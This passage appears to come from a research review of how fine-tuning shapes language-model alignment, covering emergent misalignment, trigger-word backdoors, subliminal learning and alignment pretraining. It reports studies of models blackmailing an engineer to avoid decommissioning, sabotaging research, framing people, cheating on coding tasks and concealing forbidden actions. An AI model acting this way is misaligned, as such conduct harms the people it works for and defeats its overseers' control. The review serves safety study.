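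Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the character of the answers directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They kept users' questions about health, careers and cars the same and had a model answer them in an evil character. Fine-tuning on these answers produced much more misalignment than fine-tuning on answers that were merely wrong. It also left scores on a test of general knowledge almost unchanged, while the wrong answers lowered them, so lost ability can't explain the misalignment. But the evil answers are openly malicious, so this training set specified much more of the resulting behavior than insecure code does.

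Su and colleagues also showed that such a character can stay hidden. They trained models on 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger word and 500 harmless answers to prompts without it. The models showed the trait strongly when the trigger was present and almost not at all otherwise, so an ordinary test would have missed it.

### One direction or several

A related explanation treats a model's internal state at a given layer, which is a long list of numbers, as a point in space. Subtracting the average state during harmless answers from the average during harmful ones gives a direction in that space. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. This suggests that the models share a representation of misalignment, although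 different parts of the network may produce it in each model.

*Follow the Gradient* also reports an argument that training would lead to the broad solution because that solution is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data better. If so, training favors general harmfulness for much the same reason that it favors a more extractable feature.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is one general direction. The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code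 direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

The format of the examples may explain much of this. The medical and financial sets both consist of requests for advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, the code versions were on average 52.5% less effective at producing misaligned answers.

The researchers could also predict, before fine-tuning, which requests would later draw harmful answers. They measured how far the original model's activations on a request were from its average activations on the training prompts. Closer requests later drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. The correlation for single requests is probably weaker, because the researchers grouped requests into bins of up to 20 and reported results from the best layer. Models that were only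 instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Their results are evidence against a persona that takes over everywhere, but they are compatible with one that fine-tuning ties more strongly to requests resembling the training prompts than to others. Some account of this kind is needed to explain why strengthening a single feature had such large effects in Vetter and colleagues' models.

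Researchers have also pointed to how quickly the behavior reverses, as if a switch were flipped back. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw this too in *An Emergent Mirage*, where about 40 examples of sound financial advice realigned a misaligned model and further bad advice had little effect on it. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

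Models with the same misalignment rate can still behave differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the worst possible increase. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. If there is a latent character, it seems to vary with the training set.

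### Overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein instead attribute the misalignment to training for too long. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They did this twice for nearly all the open models, using different random seeds.

The models completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would..." The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship," while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code.

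Only two of the 12 open models met this standard in both runs, and three more met it in one. The table shows the two that met it in both. Its middle columns describe the last checkpoint before the insecure copy scored significantly lower than the secure one.

| Model and run | Examples seen by then | Coding task learned by then | Final gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | about 1,000 | 93% | 3.06 |
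| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | about 1,000 | 100% | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | about 3,100 | 97% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | about 1,500 | 75% | 1.21 |

In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided a significant gap while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. With 720 completions per model, a small increase in harmful answers could have gone unnoticed even where there was no significant gap.

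The effect grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for this correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two results are compatible, because Domingues and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only above 200 billion.

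These findings weaken the inference to a latent character in two ways. First, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned nearly all of the narrow task from about a thousand examples without becoming detectably malicious, and the harmful behavior appeared only with further training. The model could therefore learn the task without adopting the character. Second, most of the models never adopted the broad rule consistently, although they trained on the same examples. If the character had been equally easy to bring out in every pretrained model, they should all have adopted the rule consistently.

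The smaller models were presumably also trained on text about villains and can write their lines. If so, they differ from the larger ones mainly in which rule they tend to learn, as the models in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments did. That supports the more modest claim that the examples fit more than one rule and the learner's bias determined which one it learned.

Overtraining also explains when misalignment appears better than it explains why it takes this form. The later examples of insecure code contain no more about guns or betrayal than the earlier ones, so that content must still come from pretraining. And the model made only one pass through 5,400 examples, so "overtraining" is a strong word for it.

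How well early stopping works also depends on the subject. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same sentences. On average, this happened when the models had learned only 39% of the task, and early stopping never prevented it while keeping 90% of the task. Some of this is expected because reckless medical advice is close in content to sentences about harm and safety. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with risky financial advice. They tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B, but no run fit the training data equally well and left the model clearly better aligned. When the training data is advice, stopping early may simply mean that the model learns less of both the task and the misaligned behavior.

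### Forty-nine values, one at a time

Developers usually fine-tune a model to improve it, but training sets meant for improvement can have side effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these effects systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, and trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. In one version, each copy trained on 4,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer followed the value more closely. In another, each copy learned to imitate answers written to express the value.

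Each copy then faced dilemmas in which two values called for different actions. Let *a* be how often the model followed some value before training and *a*′ how often it did so afterward. The effect of training on value *v* on another value *w* is

$$G(v,w)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

If a model chooses the honest action 60% of the time before training on patience and 80% after, it has closed half of the remaining gap to 100%, so *G* is 0.5. If it never chooses the honest action after training, *G* is −1.

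Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. One method used a standard tool to turn written descriptions of the values into vectors, then compared the vectors. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. Other methods used the model's activations. For each value, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations for answers that followed the value and those for answers that opposed it. The more similar these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to increase the other, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. The highest correlation possible with this approach was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on patience may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects patience.

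The sentence-comparison tool failed with descriptions but did much better when Liu and colleagues gave it example answers instead, though still not as well as the activations. So a value's description seems to be a worse guide than the behavior that goes with it. The comparison may slightly understate how useful descriptions are, because the researchers had removed near-duplicate values, for which descriptions would presumably have worked best, and because a thoughtful person might predict more from a description than the tool can.

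Choosing training examples by what they appear to be about is still risky. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who collected a thousand warm, sympathetic replies to make a model kinder would probably not foresee this by reading them, because each reply could be accurate and kind. Comparing activations before training could suggest which other behaviors to check, but a correlation of 0.45 leaves about four fifths of the variation in rank unexplained. Developers would still have to test the trained model on behaviors they did not intend to change.

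### A preference for owls in a list of numbers

In *subliminal learning*, the examples have no visible connection to what the model learns. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, which never mention owls. After this training, the student is much more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favorite animal.

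Syla and Li explain this by adding up faint associations. Let *s* be the instruction to love owls, *p*₍i₎ a request for numbers and *r*₍i₎ the teacher's reply. Over *n* examples, the total evidence for the instruction is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(r_i\mid p_i,s)-\log P(r_i\mid p_i)\right]$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a reply. Suppose the instruction makes each list just 1% more probable. One list is then almost worthless as evidence, but 7,500 lists together favor the instruction by a factor of about 10³² (1.01⁷⁵⁰⁰). Fine-tuning on the lists moves the student in the direction in which the instruction would have moved it. Syla and Li therefore see such experiments as amplifying tendencies that were already latent in the student.

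The probabilities in this sum belong to a particular model, so the same lists might be no evidence about owls to a model with different associations. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding consistent with this, that the effect is reliable only when teacher and student start from the same initial parameters. Its main experiments used matching teachers and students, and the results still varied. After training on 7,500 number lists, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.8 in Llama 3 8B. For some animals, the probability stayed flat or fell.

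A shared starting point is not always necessary. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used one model to select, from an ordinary preference data set, the pairs that an instruction such as "respond in Spanish" would make slightly more likely. The data contained no Spanish, yet a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. Such effects also transferred between model families, so different models must share some of the faint associations that this selection relies on.

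## Teaching by explanation and by changing the earlier training

If lists of numbers can change a model's favorite animal, training text can affect a behavior without containing any examples of it. Developers can use this deliberately. When a small fine-tuning set mostly selects among rules the model already favors, adding more examples of the same kind achieves little. A developer can instead add indirect evidence for the intended rule, such as the reasons behind a decision. Or she can change the documents the model trains on before post-training, so that it already favors a different rule when it starts training on the examples.

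Reasons can help because the same action can follow from different rules. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant declines to backdate an invoice. The refusal fits both "don't do what an auditor would notice" and "don't mislead people who rely on the books." If the assistant adds that the tax office would be working from a false date, the example favors the second rule. De la Fuente and Conmy got a simple version of this effect by stating the boxing policy in each training answer. But a stated reason is also text to imitate, so a model could learn to recite it and otherwise behave as before.

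### Blackmail in a fictional inbox

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies did alarming things in fictional emergencies. In one test, a model read in a company's email that a man called Kyle was about to decommission it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behavior in its Claude models. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the data meant to make the model harmless consisted of conversations with a user, without any software tools. That had been enough while people used the models mainly for chat, but the training did not carry over to tasks in which the model reads email and acts by itself.

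A simple change to the old data helped a little. The researchers left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools and more varied standing instructions. The tools were of no use for the requests, and every conversation still had a human user. Even so, models trained by reinforcement learning on a mix that included these versions improved somewhat faster on the fictional emergencies. The old conversations were presumably consistent with both "behave well" and the narrower rule "behave well in plain chats," and a few irrelevant tools may have been enough evidence against the narrower rule.

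### Ten thousand refusals, with and without reasons

The obvious remedy, training on situations like the test, had only a modest effect. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI always resisted the temptation. Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell from 22% to 15%. Using the model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning to select transcripts worked even less well, apparently because its scores were a poor measure of good conduct in such situations.

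The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the AI resisted. The AI now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation. In one transcript generated without the instruction, an AI that inspects ship propellers mainly weighs safety against speed and dismisses sabotage in one sentence. In another, generated with the instruction, an AI that could falsify performance data goes through its obligations, objects that the performance measure is unfair and looks for a proper way to complain. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

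In the most efficient set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no temptations for the AI. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defenses to act more freely without human approval, although an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, asks what caused the earlier failure and suggests ways to speed up approval.

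| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the fictional tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and discusses the ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

If each conversation were 1,000 to 3,000 tokens long, the advice set would have 1,000 to 3,000 conversations, so it is a small fine-tuning set. Its quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of making it, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and act, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data.

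The comparison between refusals with and without reasons may not isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers sampled new responses instead of adding reasons to the old ones, so tone and wording may have changed too. The number of transcripts is unlikely to explain the difference, since sets cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results.

The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test had no such general benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This training had made the test a less reliable measure of the model's general behavior.

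### What the model already had

Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote the advice in the training set using the constitution, so it could already write good answers when given the right text. In terms of the three grades of latency, this kind of ethical reasoning was available, and fine-tuning moved it toward being the default. The figure of three million tokens is therefore weak evidence of how much training data a model would need if it lacked this ability or had not been through Anthropic's earlier post-training.

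As in the owl experiment, the researchers removed an instruction and trained a model on the output of a teacher with the same origin. Some of the effect may therefore have come from faint statistical traces of the instruction rather than from the arguments that a human reader would notice.

A later experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories based on Claude's constitution. They used these to train small adapters for four families of open models, so the teacher and students had different origins. As a control, they made a second set in nearly the same way from a handbook with no ethical content, which was about careful work. Neither set included a harmful request.

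The adapters trained on the constitution made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In email scenarios like the one with Kyle, they almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information. The control adapters made models worse at resisting jailbreaks, so well-written text from Claude was not enough by itself. Lowet and Kurzeja had first tried training directly on harmful requests that a model refused and jailbreaks that succeeded, but this carried over poorly to new jailbreaks.

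Part of the improvement may come from greater caution in general. The version that worked best, which subtracts the control adapter from the constitutional one, refused innocent requests more often. The increase was comparable to that from a standard method for strengthening refusals (10 to 18 percentage points across the group). This version also scored lower on coding and tool use. The main results come from a model with only four billion parameters, and the effects in other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

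### A constitution in the training documents

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the training that came before the conversations. They trained a base model on documents that Claude had written about the constitution (midtraining), then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. The documents included imitation blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, some of them critical of the constitution, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well.

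Training on a large collection of such documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the material was specifically about blackmail. But this took far more text than the advice did. One collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the amount of text approached 350 million tokens.

The researchers wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. The narrator describes what is going on in the AI's mind, so the stories show its motives as well as its actions. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the descriptions of the AI's mind matter or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

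Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents about the constitution into questions and answers and trained other models on those. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the questions and answers did, but the difference was much smaller on open-ended questions. They suggest that a model gets its knowledge of the world mostly from documents. It may learn from a chat transcript only that the assistant tends to make such statements, whether or not they are true.

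Knowing the constitution is different from following it. Models that remembered its content better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had absorbed some of it. But the models had trained on different numbers of documents, and more documents could improve both recall and behavior without one causing the other. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently represent Claude's values as facts about a character without fully adopting them.

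### Was pretraining to blame?

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's harmlessness training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. The harmlessness training might also have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction. They now think the gap was largely responsible.

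In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is consistent with the model's safety training being attached to one character and its expectations about other AIs coming from elsewhere. Stories about good AIs also reduced misbehavior, with no change to the fine-tuning data. Models kept improving as reinforcement learning continued, including one that had trained on no special documents. If reinforcement learning had been causing the misbehavior, more of it should have made things worse.

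The last argument works better against the explanation about harmlessness training than against the one about side effects. The researchers used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so the runs provide little evidence about what training on code or mathematics might do. The stories' success is also indirect evidence, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Training models that differ only in their pretraining text would be a stronger test.

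### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* reports such a test. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out about 9% of the pretraining data, removing most discussion of AI along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose well, for one model, or badly, for the other.

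The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. About two thirds of the scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and resembled situations described in the synthetic documents. The rest came from textbook material that the researchers had kept out of those documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

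| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, even on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is more modest. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% shows little inclination either way. The filtered model had very little text about AI to learn from, yet it chose the aligned action well over half the time. It had apparently learned some preference for that action from other human writing, and the usual discussion of AI weakened that preference.

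All four models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed afterward to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. The many safety examples in the post-training data did not make up for the lack of aligned documents. They mostly concerned misuse and toxic content and had little to do with an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers.

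The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary model after post-training. This counts against the simplest explanation, that models just imitate the AIs described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that training can more easily target bad behavior that a model has already learned to represent.

The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two options in a single turn is very different from acting over a long task. They trained small models, mostly with one run per condition, and used no reinforcement learning. Their aligned documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

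### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI used the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* in a March 2026 study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The researchers worked with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, a second on misaligned documents and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, mostly with reinforcement learning, and gave none of them safety training that could hide the documents' effects.

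On the original two-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than before. On more realistic chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. On tests with tools and longer tasks, such as programming problems that a model could solve only by cheating, the three models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI's researchers suspect that training on any documents about alignment made the subject more salient, however the fictional AIs behaved.

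OpenAI's experiments used about 340 million tokens, roughly as much as Anthropic's collection of constitutional documents, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the different results well. The content, the later training and most of the tests differed. The blackmail test was the only one that closely matched, and OpenAI's aligned documents helped there too.

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a project by Desiree Cho and colleagues that falls between the two. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. The model blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. On tests that put the model under pressure or set its values against each other, its advantage disappeared after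 fine-tuning. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the documents made little lasting difference, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of reasons in Anthropic's refusals. But the formats were very different, and Cho's team suspects that its reasoning passages may not have been specific enough.

These studies change the documents and then measure behavior on general alignment tests. Baines and colleagues' trading clerk remains the clearest case of identical fine-tuning examples teaching different rules after different documents. In that case, the documents supplied the bias that settled which rule the model took from ambiguous examples, but a small number of contrary examples could still override it.

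Developers may not gain much by starting earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of pretraining documents, so that post-training only needs to attach the assistant to a character the model already has. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their aligned documents by adding them in roughly the last tenth of the base model's training, or even the last hundredth. Adding documents this late saves a lot of compute, because a developer can try several sets without repeating pretraining.

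### Can this be right if alignment training generalizes poorly?

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team, which Lindsey leads, studies what happens inside models and now investigates actual misbehavior, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

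The two accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Much of what Kutasov and colleagues report is poor generalization. Chat training did not extend to tools, and training on ten thousand refusals barely changed the target behavior. The advice set succeeded, but the researchers found it after trying many alternatives. Both accounts are true if most alignment data fails to generalize but a few carefully made sets do.

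They also concern different models and different evidence. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their main tests used fictional scenarios. Anthropic finished pretraining both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in their pretraining data, but a model may still recognize that a scenario is fictional. Lindsey was writing about much more capable models, some of which had misbehaved outside any test. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check whether it behaves well for good reasons.

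The separate audit counts in favor of Kutasov and colleagues, because the advice set improved behavior that it had not been built to improve. But the audit is not enough to set aside Lindsey's assessment. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and serious incidents have happened since then. Kutasov and colleagues never claimed that their methods would prevent every failure, and they say the methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged that. Lindsey's statement is a general judgment by someone close to the evidence, and the word "often" is compatible with considerable success.

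On present evidence, explanations and documents can extend good behavior well beyond the examples, but nobody can yet predict how far a particular set will extend it. The blackmail results are encouraging because three groups, using different models and documents, found some improvement. But blackmail is a single famous scenario, and all three groups found that such documents had uneven or uncertain effects elsewhere.

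### How far the likeness to grammar goes

In POSH-Bench, putting the deciding sentences back into the training text made little difference, and what the models did learn came mostly from other sentences. Anthropic's results look similar at first, because related material again helped more than direct examples of the target behavior. Examples of an AI resisting temptation helped only slightly, while advice about other people's dilemmas and stories about difficult conversations helped a lot.

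But direct evidence was weak for different reasons in the two cases. The deciding sentences in POSH-Bench were rare, so the models may have seen too few of them. Anthropic's refusals filled the entire fine-tuning set, but they were also consistent with rules that were too narrow. When the same kind of scenario came with better responses, direct evidence worked about as well as the advice, although it took 28 times as many tokens.

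The indirect evidence also had a different origin. The language learner in POSH-Bench got ordinary sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which nobody writes to teach a child or a model about reflexives. In the terms of learning theory, Anthropic's model had a helpful teacher, because Claude wrote the advice with the constitution at hand and researchers kept the versions that worked.

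Explanation has no real counterpart in the grammar debate. Children learn to move the right auxiliary to the front of a question without anyone telling them why, and most parents could not tell them. Adults can give reasons for moral rules, even if much of what they say to young children is "no!" or "don't!" A set of ten thousand refusals resembles those prohibitions without reasons. A set of advice is closer to telling a child that her brother is allergic to nuts, which lets her work out what to do about a cake. The explanation doesn't guarantee that she will care about her brother when nobody is watching.

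## What needs dense supervision, and what density does not fix

Explaining the reason for a rule helps a model with a new case only if that reason determines what to do in the case. Otherwise the training data has to include the case itself, and a small set omits many cases. A situation that arises once in 1,000 requests has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being absent from a random set of 1,000 examples. A 95% chance of including it at least once requires about 3,000 examples.

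A single gap may not matter, but a fine-tuning set usually has many. Suppose half of all requests are of common types, and the other half are spread over 500 situations, each accounting for one request in 1,000. A random set of 1,000 examples will miss about 184 of these situations, so about 18% of users' requests will be of a kind absent from the set.

Developers can estimate this share without knowing which situations they have missed. It roughly equals the number of situations that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size, according to a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. In this example, about 184 situations would occur exactly once, which again gives 18%.

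Common features also become rare in combination. If one request in ten is in German, one in ten comes from someone upset, and one in ten is about medicine, only one in 1,000 will have all three features, assuming they are independent. A curator can make up for this by writing examples for rare situations, but only for those she thinks of.

### Rules that a model cannot guess

Leaving a situation out of the fine-tuning set does little harm if a latent rule covers it. For example, a model can write a eulogy for a difficult uncle without having seen one in fine-tuning. Coverage matters most for rules that somebody simply decided on.

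Take a shop that sells 40 categories of goods and accepts returns in some of them. If the rule is that customers can't return things that spoil, a capable model may need only two or three examples, because it already knows that fish spoils and a lamp doesn't. If the owner decided each category arbitrarily, there are 2⁴⁰ possible policies and each example reveals the answer for only one category, so the model needs at least 40 examples. If examples arrive at random and the categories are equally common, it will take 171 on average to see every category at least once.

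Boundaries have a similar problem. Suppose a manager must approve refunds above 230 euros. With 100 examples scattered at random over orders of up to 1,000 euros, the nearest examples on either side of the limit will be about 20 euros apart on average, and the model has to guess where the limit falls between them. Two well-chosen examples, at 229 and 231 euros, would do better than the random set. A sentence in the model's instructions would also do better, if the developer can state the rule.

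Exceptions are harder because they are usually rarer than the rule they modify. If the limit doesn't apply to faulty heaters, which make up one order in 2,000, a random set of 1,000 examples will probably contain none. But it will contain plenty of evidence for applying the limit to everything.

### What the examples never forbid

Many of the rules that developers care about are prohibitions. For example, the shop's assistant should never reveal one customer's address to another. It never does so in a thousand good dialogues, but perhaps only because nobody asked. A model could infer the prohibition from these dialogues only if they included many occasions to reveal an address, just as a learner can infer that "last" has no passive only if the verb is common enough.

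Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answer more probable, which makes other answers to the same request less probable. How this affects other requests depends on how the model generalizes. Gold's theorem describes the worst case, in which no number of positive examples excludes a rule that permits too much.

Developers can write examples in which the assistant declines a request for a neighbor's address. They also need examples in which a customer asks for the address on her own order and gets it, or the model may learn to withhold all addresses. But a long autonomous task may not include a request to decline. A demonstration of an agent freeing up disk space without deleting the backups looks the same whether deleting them was forbidden or just unnecessary.

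Another remedy is to put the prohibition into the training text. But De la Fuente and Conmy cite *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) for the finding that models can fail to learn negations in their training data. A model can have this problem and still understand negation, since it can often obey a "never" in its prompt. A developer who adds documents about what the assistant never does should therefore test whether the "never" had any effect.

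### Which stage sets a model's values

Preference training supplies negative evidence, but *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual preference pairs contain little of it about values. The study followed four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

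Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Training one Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions. The sets leaned the same way, with about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. Both sets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

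Preference training on two popular data sets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which fits most of their results but not all. With one method, SimPO, support on climate change rose by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the preference pairs, in which the better and worse answers differed mostly in style and length and expressed much the same values.

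To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was the preferred one, DPO increased support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO, an older method that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, produced no change. So preference training can shift a model's values if the answers in each pair express different values, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the algorithm.

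These results cover small models' opinions on public questions, and they may not hold for honesty under pressure. Still, a developer can have 150,000 preference pairs that contain almost no negative evidence about the value she wants to teach.

### How long the training lasts

A model can lose a behavior it learned from examples when a developer later trains it on something else. For example, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless.

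In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but when trained on negative reviews they lost this tone faster and ended up more negative than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

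Some decline was inevitable because the second round trained the models to write negatively, but surprisingly, more positive training made the decline faster. In another test, Ji and colleagues compared snapshots from different points in fine-tuning. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was negligible in one. They interpret this as evidence of a pull toward pretraining. But the later snapshot had already passed through the earlier state, which could also make that state easy to recover.

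Their theory treats training as data compression and predicts that a disturbance, such as further training, damages the model's fit to a data set in inverse proportion to the set's size. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about eight million times as large as a thousand ordinary examples, so the theory, taken literally, implies that further training would erode the fit to those examples about eight million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. However, the proof assumes that the model compresses all the data together, while real training uses the sets one after another. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect the fit to a small set to be fragile, but the eight-million figure should not be read as a forecast.

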